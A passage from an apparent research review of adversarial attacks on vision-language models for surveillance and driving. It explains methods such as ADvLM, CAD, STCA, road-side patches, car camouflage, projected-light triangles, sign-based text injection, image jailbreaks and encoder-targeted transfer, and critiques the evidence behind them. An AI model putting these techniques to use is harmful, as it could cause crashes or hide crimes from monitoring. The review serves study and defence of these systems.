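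When the prompt didn't list the types of event to look for, the model's alarms were usually right, but it raised very few of them. On ShanghaiTech, it caught at most 18% of the anomalous clips, and fewer than 3% with several of the prompts. Adding a list of event types raised the best result to 53% on ShanghaiTech and 34% on CHAD. Such a list may help less with incidents it leaves out.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the model can see the events but lacks the confidence to flag them without a list. The large effect of the list supports this, though frame sampling may also contribute to the missed events. They chose Gemini because they understood it to analyse continuous video rather than separate frames, but the Google documentation quoted earlier describes a service that extracts one frame per second. If that rate applied here, the model received only one to three frames per clip. A clip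 counted as anomalous if even one of its frames was, so some of the sampled frames may have shown nothing unusual.

*Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency and calls it a normality bias. Models asked directly about surveillance video often fail to recognise crime and describe events as milder than they were. The paper attributes this partly to training data in which ordinary, safe scenes are far more common.

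The results are better when the task is simple. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) had four small open models describe each video. A separate text classifier, which like the operator relied entirely on the model's words, then chose the label that best followed from the description. On RWF-2000, a collection of videos labelled as fighting or normal, accuracy was between 82% and 86%, but the models also reported fights in 8.5% to 24.5% of the normal videos. Blurring faces for privacy lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points, even though blurring faces doesn't hide a fight. Benschop and colleagues consider the models promising for detecting fights but not yet reliable enough for complex surveillance without human supervision.

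Poor picture quality causes further errors. *RobustA* (2025) found that anomaly detectors that combine video and sound perform much worse when fog or motion blur degrades the picture or background chatter degrades the sound.

Researchers have tested deliberate manipulation much less for monitoring than for driving. Bin Jahlan and colleagues cite at least seven papers on attacks against driving models. *VMDT* (2025), a benchmark for video models, includes 1,523 pairs of clean and altered videos, but these come from general collections rather than surveillance cameras.

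*FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a defence, includes a direct test on surveillance footage in an appendix. The test used targeted white-box attacks on two anomaly detection systems that turn video into text, Holmes-VAU and LAVAD. For normal videos, the attacker tried to make the model report a car accident, and for videos of real incidents, to make it say that everything was normal.

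The results use a measure called AUROC, the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen anomalous frame a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| System | ShanghaiTech, clean | ShanghaiTech, attacked | UCF-Crime, clean | UCF-Crime, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes-VAU | 95.6% | 16.0% | 88.9% | 14.2% |
| LAVAD | 91.0% | 21.4% | 80.3% | 18.7% |

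Values this far below 50% mean the attack largely reversed the ranking, so normal footage usually ranked as more suspicious than real incidents. The attacker did this by altering both kinds of video in opposite directions. Someone who wanted to hide a single burglary would alter only the footage of it, and the table doesn't show how often that would succeed.

The small size of the changes also limits how far the test's results apply to real recordings. The standard limit in *FrameShield*, which apparently applied here too, is half a brightness level. An ordinary video file stores only whole levels, so rounding would remove nearly all of the change. Both systems are evidently very sensitive to pixel values fed to them directly, but an attacker working through a saved recording would need larger changes.

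## What have attacks on driving models shown?

Researchers have altered driving footage so that VLMs answer questions about it less accurately, and similar noise made a simulated car collide more often. It is much less clear how often such an attack would cause a dangerous mistake, because most published figures include any drop in a score or any reworded description. The evidence comes mainly from three attacks, ADvLM (2024), CAD (2025) and STCA (2026), which alter the video frames themselves rather than adding a border.

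### Many phrasings and a moving view

Zhang and colleagues presented ADvLM in November 2024 as the first attack designed for driving VLMs. They named two difficulties with such attacks. People phrase the same instruction differently, such as "turn left ahead" and "turn left at the intersection", so noise tuned to one phrasing may fail with another. The view also changes as the car moves, so noise made for one video frame may fail on the next.

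To deal with the first difficulty, they had GPT-4V reword each instruction t and kept the versions tᵢ with the lowest value of

B(t, tᵢ) = SE(tᵢ) + β · D(t, tᵢ)

SE is semantic entropy, which is low when a model's answers to a prompt keep the same meaning. D is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the word vectors of the two prompts. Zhang and colleagues say the formula selects varied wording with a constant meaning. With a positive β, however, it favours versions close to the original, so any variety must come from GPT-4V.

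To address the second difficulty, the program selects key frames using the model's attention maps, which show how much the model relies on each part of a picture. It starts with the first frame and repeatedly adds the frame whose map least resembles the average map of those already chosen. For Dolphins, it chose six frames from clips of up to 16 frames. The attacker then searches for one noise pattern that produces the wrong answer across the key frames, the reworded prompts and artificially shifted viewpoints. The noise could change a pixel's brightness by at most 0.1 of the full range, or about 25 levels.

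The table gives the overall scores, which combine accuracy, wording and grades from a GPT model. PGD serves as the comparison.

| Model and source of the noise | No attack | PGD | ADvLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, white-box | 56.55 | 42.49 | 39.58 |
| Dolphins, white-box | 42.63 | 33.60 | 32.99 |
| DriveLM, noise made on Dolphins | 56.55 | 52.10 | 49.06 |
| Dolphins, noise made on DriveLM | 42.63 | 40.53 | 39.54 |

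In the white-box tests, plain PGD did nearly as much damage as ADvLM, especially on Dolphins. ADvLM's prompt library matters more when the phrasing varies. When Zhang and colleagues asked DriveLM each question in five equivalent ways, the drop caused by PGD shrank from 14.06 points to 1.67, and the drop caused by ADvLM from 16.97 to 6.62. Even with the library, ADvLM lost more than half of its effect, so an attacker who doesn't know how a driving program words its questions should expect a much weaker result than the headline figure.

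The evidence for the choice of key frames is weaker. Dolphins scored 42.63 without an attack, 42.31 with four key frames, 39.54 with six and 41.67 with eight. It is hard to see why going from six frames to eight would remove most of the effect, so six may just have happened to work best in this test.

### From wrong answers to wrong driving

In a closed-loop test, the model's output steers the car, which changes the next picture the model receives. Such a test can show how an attack changes the car's driving, which scores on stored footage can't. Zhang and colleagues ran one on the driving model LMDrive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The ADvLM attack raised the simulator's score for collisions with other vehicles from 0.83 to 2.95 and its score for running red lights from 0.65 to 1.47. Another attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), raised them to 1.45 and 1.32.

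Making the car leave the road required a less sophisticated attack. The off-road score was 1.44 without an attack, 5.19 with ADvLM and 5.20 with PGD. Even FGSM, an older method that takes a single gradient step, raised it to 4.58. The comparison doesn't include random noise of the same strength, which might have had a similar effect.

The trial on a real vehicle has the same gap. Zhang and colleagues connected Dolphins to a prototype autonomous vehicle, told it to go straight, and added noise to the camera's digital output. The vehicle left its route in seven of ten runs with the noise and in none of ten without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In two of the seven runs, the system gave a warning and braked within half a second. The trial doesn't show whether the vehicle went off course because of the noise's crafted pattern or simply because the picture was so noisy.

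### A false story from perception to plan

Wang and colleagues followed in January 2025 with Cascading Adversarial Disruption (CAD), which they describe as the first black-box attack made for driving VLMs. Driving models typically work in stages, first identifying what is there, then predicting what it will do, and then planning a response. Wang and colleagues argue that later stages may correct an isolated error in the first, so the attacker should plant errors that support one another.

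GPT-4o writes this set backwards. It starts with a bad plan, such as driving on when the car should stop, then invents a prediction that would justify the plan and a false perception that would justify the prediction. The attacker joins these into one text and alters the picture to match it, using CLIP as the surrogate. The search minimises

L = α · L_l + β · L_h + γ · L_d

The first term, L_l, is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the altered picture and the false text. L_d is the similarity between the altered picture and the clean one, so lowering it moves the picture away from its original meaning.

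L_h concerns risk. CLIP first judges whether the clean picture fits "A safe driving scenario" or "An unsafe driving scenario" better, and the attack pushes the altered picture towards the other one. This may make a dangerous scene seem safe, but it may also make a safe scene seem dangerous, which could lead to nothing worse than needless braking. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the attack as untargeted, even though each false text describes a specific mistake, and count any fall in the model's score or any accident-prone behaviour as a success.

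They used the same budget as ADvLM, about 25 levels. These are the overall scores, with DriveLM tested on its own benchmark and the other models on the Dolphins benchmark:

| Model | No attack | CAD | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 44.88 | 34.67 | 23% |
| DriveLM | 53.55 | 46.32 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 47.61 | 33.90 | 29% |
| InstructBLIP | 41.69 | 32.34 | 22% |
| LLaVA | 45.50 | 36.90 | 19% |
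| MiniGPT-4 | 30.21 | 26.82 | 11% |

GPT-4o's large drop is striking because the attacker couldn't see the model's parameters. However, GPT-4o also wrote the false texts and graded some of the answers, so the result may not apply to other commercial models.

DriveLM's accuracy was 70% both with and without the attack. Its overall score fell because other measures did, including a measure of how well its answers matched the reference answers, which dropped from 38 to 20. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) suggests a possible reason why accuracy didn't change. In the dataset behind DriveLM's benchmark, "going straight" is the correct answer to about 79% of the multiple-choice questions on the car's own movement. A model that always gave that answer would score above 70% on those questions without using the picture, so an attack on the picture wouldn't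 lower its accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also published a set of pictures and videos altered at several strengths, using a slightly extended version of CAD. With a budget of 0.02, or about 5 levels, Dolphins' score fell from 44.88 to 40.48 and DriveLM's from 53.55 to 48.16. Quadrupling the budget lowered the scores to 35.57 and 46.96. On DriveLM, most of the drop came from the first 5 levels, and the larger budget mainly made the noise easier to see.

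### CAD in a simulator and on small robots

In CARLA, Wang and colleagues applied CAD to LMDrive's camera images every 50 frames, and the driving score fell from 49.29 to 39.99. This score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an infraction score, which is 1 for faultless driving. The infraction score fell from 0.86 to 0.77, and route completion, only 59.3% without an attack, fell to 54.6%. Each figure is an average of three runs. Route completion without an attack varied by 6.7 points either way, so its fall could be chance. The fall in the driving score is less likely to be chance because that score varied by less than a point.

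The robot tests used two small vehicles, JetBot and LIMO, on a model track. Dolphins output a command such as "Keep going straight", and a language model, LLaMA, converted it into wheel speeds and steering angles. The vehicles completed 13 of 18 runs without an attack and 2 of 18 under attack. This is a drop of 61.11 percentage points, which Wang and colleagues report as 61.11%.

This is the largest effect in their paper, but it comes from a different kind of attack. They printed patches with no limit on the pixel changes and stuck them on a stop sign and another vehicle in the robots' path, so the result is not evidence about faint noise in a video feed. They compared patched objects with bare ones, so an ordinary printed picture might also have caused some of the failures. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tests patches separately,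 with driving models in CARLA.

### Attacking the link between neighbouring frames

In 2026, Bin Jahlan and colleagues proposed the Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack (STCA), which targets changes over time. Gemini 2.5 and Video-LLaVA, a general video model, first caption the clip, and CLIP picks the three captions that fit it best. CLIP then compares every frame with the average embedding of these captions, and the attacker alters the 60 closest matches. This favours frames that look typical of the clip. One sample caption describes a journey down a tree-lined street on a clear day, which probably fits most of the clip equally well and so doesn't help to locate a brief event.

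In the spatial stage, the object detector YOLOv8 draws boxes around objects such as cars and pedestrians. The attack changes only the pixels inside the boxes and moves the frame's embedding away from the captions. The surrogate is TCL, a model trained to match pictures with text.

The temporal stage starts from the video that the spatial stage produced. It compares the boxes in neighbouring frames and changes only pixels that lie inside a box in one frame and outside in the other, which roughly marks where objects have moved. With LanguageBind, a model that matches videos with text, as its surrogate, it tries to lower the similarity between the video and its captions. It also tries to lower

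L_temporal = average over t of mₜ · cos( E(f′ₜ), E(fₜ₊₁) )

Here E is LanguageBind's video encoder, f′ₜ is an altered frame, fₜ₊₁ is the next frame, and mₜ is a motion weight. Neighbouring frames normally have very similar embeddings. If the attack lowers that similarity enough, the encoder represents a continuous drive more like a series of unrelated pictures, and a model that relies on continuity may wrongly identify what moved or stopped.

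Bin Jahlan and colleagues tested STCA on 800 clips from BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam videos, and on 85 nuScenes scenes. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | BDD100K, spatial stage | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, spatial stage | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71% | 57.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

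They attribute the large gains on the two general models to the loss of temporal coherence. That may be right, but the temporal stage also adds 20 more search steps, a second round of pixel changes and a surrogate trained on video. Isolating the effect of coherence would have required running the same stage without L_temporal, but their additional tests varied only the budget and the number of steps.

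The spatial stage, which restricts the changes to objects, isn't clearly more effective on its own than a plain attack, though the restriction may make the changes harder to see. Against Video-LLaVA, PGD with the same surrogate succeeded in 47.2% of cases, compared with 32.6% for the spatial stage. The two were practically equal on Qwen2.5-VL, and the spatial stage did better only on Dolphins, with 46.9% against 36.2%.

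Video-LLaVA was also a partly known target, because it generated some of the captions that guided the attack and uses LanguageBind's encoder, the surrogate in the temporal stage. This can't explain the whole gain, because the success rate rose just as much on Qwen2.5-VL.

The nuScenes scenes have only about 40 frames each, fewer than the 60 that STCA selects. The attack must have altered every frame, so selecting frames by caption made no difference. This may partly explain the general models' higher rates on nuScenes, which Bin Jahlan and colleagues attribute to the shorter scenes.

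### What a success means

STCA's success rate depends on a simple count of words. The word overlap between the descriptions before and after the attack is

overlap = distinct words found in both descriptions / distinct words found in either

An attack counts as a success if the overlap is below 0.5. Suppose a model first outputs "The car moves slowly along a wet street" and then "A vehicle is driving at low speed on a rainy road". The descriptions share only the word "a" out of 17 distinct words, so the overlap is about 0.06 and the attack counts as a success, although the meaning is nearly the same. If "The traffic light ahead of the car is red" becomes "The traffic light ahead of the car is green", the descriptions share seven of nine distinct words. The overlap is then 0.78 and the attack counts as a failure, although this mistake could cause a fatal crash.

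The threshold is also easier to reach than it seems. If two descriptions each contain 30 distinct words, they must share 20 to have an overlap of 0.5. If they share 19, nearly two thirds of each description, the attack counts as a success.

Bin Jahlan and colleagues asked each model about the clean clip once and about the altered clip once. As a control, they could have asked about the clean clip twice and counted how often the overlap still fell below 0.5, which would show how many of these successes are rewordings. The attack does change the wording, since the success rate rises with the budget, but the results don't show how many of the new descriptions are false or how many of the false ones would matter to a driver.

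Other text metrics have a similar weakness. ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference, and Xie and colleagues found that it fails to reflect important details such as the key object in a scene. Grading by another language model handles paraphrases better, but GPT-4o's answers to open questions kept about 95% of their grade when Xie and colleagues replaced the driving pictures with black ones. A plausible guess can get a high grade, so these grades are a poor measure of whether a model used the picture.

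Judging attacks by how the car drives avoids the problem of wording. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if it makes the car collide, leave the road, or move too far from its lane. The paper's attack on SimLingo, a VLM-based driving model, succeeded in 87% of daytime cases. The attack requires access to the gradients of part of the model. Noise generated on SimLingo succeeded in only 13% of cases against a driving model with a different design.

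### How visible are the changes?

Bin Jahlan and colleagues call their changes imperceptible, which is doubtful given how large the changes could be. The spatial stage is allowed to change a pixel value by up to 32 levels, but its search takes only 20 steps of one level each, so it can't move a value by more than 20 unless it starts from random noise. If the temporal stage then adds up to 16, a value could end up 36 levels from the original, or 14% of the full range.

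Bin Jahlan and colleagues measured how visible their attack was with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical pictures. On BDD100K, SSIM fell from 0.93 after the spatial stage to 0.82 after both stages. On nuScenes, it was 0.79 after both stages. They describe 0.82 as well above the usual threshold but don't say what that threshold is.

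For a rough comparison, Zeng and colleagues report average SSIM values between 0.72 and 0.80 for FGSM and PGD on SimLingo's pictures, and they describe such noise as visually noticeable. Their own attack had a value of 0.96 by day. SSIM depends on the pictures, so 0.82 in one dataset may look different from 0.82 in another. Still, the nuScenes result lies within the range they consider visible, and the example of the street with snow banks had a value of only 0.74. Visibility wouldn't matter if only a program read the video, but a person reviewing the footage might well notice the noise.

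### Does training on driving make a model harder to fool?

The full STCA attack succeeded least often against Dolphins in both datasets, and Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that the model's training on driving gives it partial protection. Their table doesn't clearly support this. On BDD100K, the spatial stage worked better on Dolphins than on either general model, but the temporal stage added nothing.

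Other studies suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues found that Dolphins, a driving model, and GPT-4o were the least robust of the models they attacked. However, DriveLM, also trained for driving, lost less performance than most. Dolphins was also the easiest model to mislead in *ADVEDM*'s driving tests.

Xie and colleagues' tests suggest why Dolphins might look stable without being robust. They graded its answers from 0 to 100, first with clean pictures and then with completely black ones:

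| Task | Clean pictures | Black pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 9.59 | 11.01 |
| Prediction | 32.66 | 39.98 |
| Planning | 52.91 | 60.98 |
| Behaviour | 8.81 | 11.92 |

Dolphins did better on all four tasks without any visual information, so its answers in this test evidently depended little on what was in front of the car. A model like that may keep giving similar descriptions when an attacker alters the video, which would look like resistance in a word count. Bin Jahlan and colleagues observe that Dolphins has learned a driving vocabulary, which would also raise the overlap between any two of its answers. The evidence so far doesn't support relying on driving-specific training as a defence.

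### Why the percentages can't be ranked

| Study | Attacker's access | Budget | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ADvLM | White-box, with some transfer tests | About 25 levels | Lower benchmark score | Drop of 17.0 points on DriveLM and 9.6 on Dolphins, white-box |
| Wang and colleagues, CAD | Black-box | About 25 levels; none for printed patches | Lower score or accident-prone driving | Average relative drop of 19.6% over six models |
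| Bin Jahlan and colleagues, STCA | Black-box, with surrogates | 32 levels, then 16 | Word overlap below 0.5 | 46% to 84% of BDD100K clips, 47% to 97% of nuScenes scenes |

The results in the last column are in different units. Zhang and colleagues write "16.97%" for a drop of 16.97 points, while Wang and colleagues' percentages are relative to the score without an attack. On Dolphins, ADvLM lowered the score by 9.6 points and CAD by 10.2, both about 23% in relative terms. STCA's 46% on the same model is the share of clips for which the wording changed enough, so it doesn't mean that STCA is twice as strong.

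Bin Jahlan and colleagues compare their 83% for Video-LLaVA with the 75% they attribute to *ADVEDM*, and conclude that they outperform the state of the art. But *ADVEDM* required a specific false decision, which is much harder to produce than a reworded description. To compare the attacks fairly, researchers would have to run them on the same clips with the same budget and check whether each answer would lead to a dangerous action.

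## Would these attacks survive a real camera and an unknown model?

Large, visible patterns can survive a real camera, but changes of one or two brightness levels probably can't, because ordinary video compression is likely to remove most of them. Whether an attack works on an unknown model depends mostly on what it tries to make the model do. Attacks that make one model describe the wrong scene often work on others too, especially if the models share a vision encoder, but attacks that have to override what the language model would normally write rarely do.

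### Four routes into a feed

| Route | Adversarial border | Change of 1/255 | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a stored file | Possible | Possible if nobody compresses the file again | Access to the file |
| Intercepting data between camera and computer | Possible | Possible after the last compression step | Access to the device or its connection, and a perturbation that is ready at once |
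| Putting something on the lens or windscreen | Only a coarse, blurred one | Impossible | Brief access to the camera |
| Placing an object in the scene | Impossible | Impossible | A spot that the camera will film |

The two digital routes differ mainly in how much time the attacker has. An attacker with a stored file can compute for hours, but a live feed of 30 frames per second leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame. That is far too short for a search like TokRA's, so an attack on a live feed needs a fixed border or another universal perturbation prepared in advance. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists one such live-feed attack, HitM, which intercepts camera data before the computer's operating system processes it. Its target was an object detector, not a VLM.

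A sticker on the windscreen is too close to the lens to be in focus. If the lens opening is 2 millimetres wide, the sticker is 5 centimetres away and the camera is focused on the road, each point of the sticker blurs across about 2/50 of a radian, or 2.3 degrees. If the camera covers 120 degrees and the model receives pictures 300 pixels wide, the blur is about 6 pixels wide, the full width of the border in *Semantic Router*. The sticker could tint the edge of the picture, but the blur would erase the crafted pattern.

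An object in the scene can be in focus, but it covers only part of the picture, and that part moves and changes size as the car approaches. The attacker therefore needs a strong, visible pattern that works from many positions.

### What happens to the pixels on the way

Lens blur and exposure affect only what the camera films. A pattern that an attacker inserts digitally avoids both, but it may still have to survive rescaling and compression.

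When software shrinks a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel picture to 336 by 336, each new pixel combines about 18 old ones. If an attacker has raised half of those 18 by one brightness level and lowered the other half by one, the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the resizing method can shift all 18 in the same direction, and the change survives. Rescaling is therefore a much bigger obstacle for an attacker who doesn't know the method.

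Compression is harder to get around. The JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Common video formats work similarly. If an attacker moves every pixel in a block irregularly up or down by one level, each strength changes by about 1. The fine patterns in most blocks have strengths near zero, so with a step of 10 they round back to zero. A change of 16 levels shifts the strengths by about 16, and much of that shift remains after rounding.

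Video formats also store many frames as differences from their neighbours. An unchanging border takes little data to store, so it should survive fairly well. Noise that differs from frame to frame takes a lot, so a camera with a limited data rate has to discard much of it.

These expectations are based on how the formats work, and few measurements exist. TokRA's tests, for example, avoided compression. The best available figures on cameras come from tests of printed patterns.

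### A printed texture on film

In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) printed a crafted texture, fixed it to flat surfaces and filmed it. They attacked video models that recognise an action or predict the next one, not VLMs that answer in text. The attack is white-box and untargeted, and it succeeds when a correct prediction becomes wrong.

Their method, TARA, accounts for movement from the start. For each training clip, the researchers recorded how the chosen surface shifts, tilts and grows in the picture, and when a hand covers it. The program uses these records to place the texture on the surface in every frame. It first adjusts the texture so that the model represents all the altered clips alike, because different clips would otherwise require conflicting changes to the texture's colours. It then adjusts the texture to lower the probability of the correct answers.

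When added digitally to kitchen videos not used in training, the texture had an average success rate of 41.1% across three models. A version trained at a fixed position in the centre of the picture reached only 6.6%, barely above the 5.4% for a random texture, so a pattern designed without accounting for movement is almost useless on a moving object.

Printing and filming weakened the attack very little by comparison. On the model V-JEPA2-L, the printed texture succeeded in 32.1% of cases when the model was predicting actions and 28.2% when it was recognising them. When Xia and colleagues pasted the same kind of texture digitally into their real-world recordings, it succeeded in 32.4% and 25.8%. In simulated tests, blur weakened the attack, while noise, brightness changes and JPEG compression had little effect. The JPEG result doesn't apply to faint changes, because this texture is plainly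 visible and its colours can take any value.

### Patches beside a simulated road

The evidence for driving models comes mainly from simulation. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* tested patches against the models Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, a car travelling at 30 km/h approaches a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and the patch fills a one-square-metre advertising panel on a bus shelter. In the other, the car drives at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier.

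The attacker can't see gradients and estimates them from the models' answers with a method called natural evolution strategies:

g ≈ (1 / Nσ) · Σ [ J(θ + σεᵢ) − J(θ − σεᵢ) ] εᵢ

Here θ is the current patch, εᵢ is a random pattern, σ is the size of the trial change, and N is the number of random patterns (20). J measures how far the meaning of the model's answer is from that of a target sentence, such as advice to accelerate because the road is clear. If adding a random pattern brings the answer closer to the target than subtracting it does, the patch moves towards that pattern.

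After 150 rounds the attacker has tried 6,000 versions of the patch, and the paper gives this as the number of queries. But it also describes testing each version under five random changes of position, brightness and contrast, which would bring the total to 30,000 queries.

| Model | Unsafe advice, no patch | Unsafe advice, crosswalk patch | Unsafe advice, highway patch | Mentions the pedestrian, no patch | Mentions the pedestrian, with patch |
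|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The figures are shares of the sampled frames, and they are high for an attack that covers so little of the picture. Ten metres before the crosswalk, the patch spans 5% to 7% of the picture's width, or only 17 to 24 pixels after Dolphins' software shrinks the picture to 336 pixels across. A 512-by-512-pixel patch loses its fine detail at that size, so the effect must come from its coarse shapes and colours.

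The comparison runs had no patch, so they don't show how often a random pattern or an ordinary colourful advertisement would have caused the same advice. The random changes during training were also mild, with shifts of up to 5 pixels and brightness within 10% of normal. They included no blur, rain or glare.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile. The paper reports that the attacks failed at distances above 30 metres, yet on the highway they succeeded in about seven sampled frames in a row. The samples are half a second apart, and a car at 85 km/h covers nearly 12 metres in that time, so seven consecutive samples would span about 70 metres. The paper leaves tests with physical displays on a closed course to future work.

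### Camouflage on another car

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* covers a whole simulated car with a crafted texture and tests Dolphins, a driving model, on images of the car from outside. The attacker optimizes the texture so that the features in the model's vision encoder, and in the layer after it, differ as much as possible from those the normal car produces. This optimization doesn't use a text prompt, so the same texture can work whatever question someone asks.

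The attack succeeded in 78% of planning tests, 56% of prediction tests and 28% of perception tests, an average of 54%. A random texture, used as a control, caused no failures. But it changed the wording of Dolphins' answers, lowering their average similarity to the original answers from 1 to 0.60. This is direct evidence that a test based on wording can register an attack when the driving decision hasn't changed.

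The paper also reports 78% success at a distance of 5 metres and 56% at 10 metres. It gives the same two percentages for planning and prediction, so it is unclear what the distance figures cover. The camera angles are a bigger problem for applying the results to dashcams. The tests used pitch angles of 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees, which apparently means that the camera looked down on the car, as a surveillance camera on a pole would. A dashcam looks almost straight ahead, and the attack became weaker as the angle got smaller.

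According to the paper, this physical camouflage attack is far stronger than a digital one, which averaged 7%, though the three digital results it lists (4%, 2% and 8%) average less than 5%. But that digital attack was a weak example, since *ADVEDM* misled the same model in about 80% of its driving tests with faint digital changes. The camouflage attack works mainly in white-box settings.

### A flashlight and a printed sign

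Projected light is easier to deploy than a painted car. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a flashlight, a transparent plastic sheet and a paper cutout to project a coloured triangle onto objects. Nine numbers set the triangle's position (two), size (one), colour (three) and corners (three). A genetic algorithm starts with 50 random triangles, combines and varies the most effective ones, and repeats this for up to 200 generations.

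The triangles lowered the accuracy of four CLIP models on 300 digital photographs from 93–98% to 11–36%. For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues filmed household objects for 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod. In their examples, VLMs mistook a backpack for a vase and a bowl on a shelf for a coffee table with a sink.

The digital figures probably overstate what a flashlight can do. The digital triangle is a half-transparent colour laid over the picture, which can darken bright areas, whereas real light can only brighten them. On a road, the beam would also have to show up in daylight. A fixed indoor surveillance camera is a more plausible target, because the scene stays still and the attacker can choose the moment.

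Printed text is simpler than any of these methods because the attacker needs no gradients, queries or surrogate model. VLMs can read, so a false statement or an instruction on a sign may end up in the description or influence the answer. People can read the sign too, which is a drawback for the attacker, but letters they can read from a distance also survive blur and compression and can affect any model that reads them.

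### Between driving models

An attacker who puts a patch on a billboard usually doesn't know which model a passing car uses. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* repeats the CARLA scenarios and shows each patch to all three models. These are the success rates at the crosswalk:

| Patch made on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
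|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

On the highway, the patches succeeded in 62% to 74% of cases against models they weren't trained on. A single patch trained on all three models succeeded in 64% to 70%. Each combination had only five runs per scenario, with 8 to 12 frames per run. A patch made for OmniDrive succeeded against it 84.4% of the time in this study, but the earlier study reported 71.8% in what looks like the same scenario, so differences of 10 points between models mean little.

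The paper's numbers don't support its conclusion that models with CLIP-type encoders, Dolphins and LeapVAD, share weaknesses and that OmniDrive's different encoder partly protects it. The paper defines the transfer rate as a patch's success on the new model divided by its success on the model it was made for. For the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, that is 72.1 / 71.7, or about 1.01, but the paper prints 0.85, which comes from dividing by OmniDrive's 84.4 instead. The highway table has the same error. With the correct value, OmniDrive's average rate for patches made for the other models rises from 0.81 to 0.89 at the crosswalk, making it the most exposed of the three models.

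With every transferred patch, the models still gave unsafe advice far more often than they did without a patch. But that comparison again lacks an ordinary poster as a control. If any bright pattern in that place confuses these models, part of the apparent transfer would be a general weakness that needs no crafted pattern.

### Why jailbreaks stay put and false descriptions travel

Studies of general VLMs seem to disagree about whether attacks transfer from one model to another. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested image jailbreaks, which are images crafted to make a model give harmful help that its training should prevent, on more than 40 open models. The images always worked on the model they were made for, usually within 500 search steps, but almost never on another. Images made on eight models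 at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% in making three closed OpenAI models, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, give false descriptions of pictures. The attacker repeatedly crops a random part of the picture, enlarges it and moves its embedding towards that of a different picture, using open encoders as stand-ins for the closed models.

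Both results can be true because a jailbreak has to make the language model act against its training, while a false description only requires the model to process misleading visual tokens as usual. Different encoders learn from similar collections of captioned photographs, so a change that makes several of them represent a dog as a cat has a good chance of working on another.

The attacks also target different parts of the model. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized their images through the whole model, from the vision encoder to the words of the answer. In one test, two models started with the same vision encoder, language model and connecting layer, but for one of them the developers had first trained the connecting layer separately before training it together with the language model. This difference was enough to stop the jailbreak from transferring, so the image must have relied on details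 beyond the encoder.

Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models, and then only partially. When two models differed only in some extra training data, images made to attack one raised the other's rate of harmful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Images made using larger groups of these nearly identical models worked better on a similar target.

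With video too, I2V-MLLM's attack on an image model's features transferred much better than attacks through a complete video model. As with a jailbreak, the attacker in *Semantic Router* computes the border through the whole model and wants exact words, which may be why the border didn't transfer among the three models tested. An attacker who only wants a monitoring system to misdescribe a scene is more likely to succeed than one who wants a particular command.

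### The shared vision encoder

Many developers build on a public vision encoder, and this helps an attacker who can't see the rest of the system. Suppose φ is the encoder and g is everything after it. If the attacker finds a perturbation δ for which

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x_target), then g(φ(x + δ)) ≈ g(φ(x_target))

for any g that doesn't react strongly to small differences. The attacker never needs to see g. Two companies could train different language models on different data, and the same altered picture could mislead both if they had left the encoder unchanged.

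The computation is cheap as well. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the encoders of four open VLMs, which contain between 1.6% and 18% of the models' parameters. With a budget of about 13 levels, at least 93% of the altered pictures led to a description that a judging model considered different from the original. Making the model describe a chosen other picture was much harder:

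| Model | Different description | Chosen false description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2 | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

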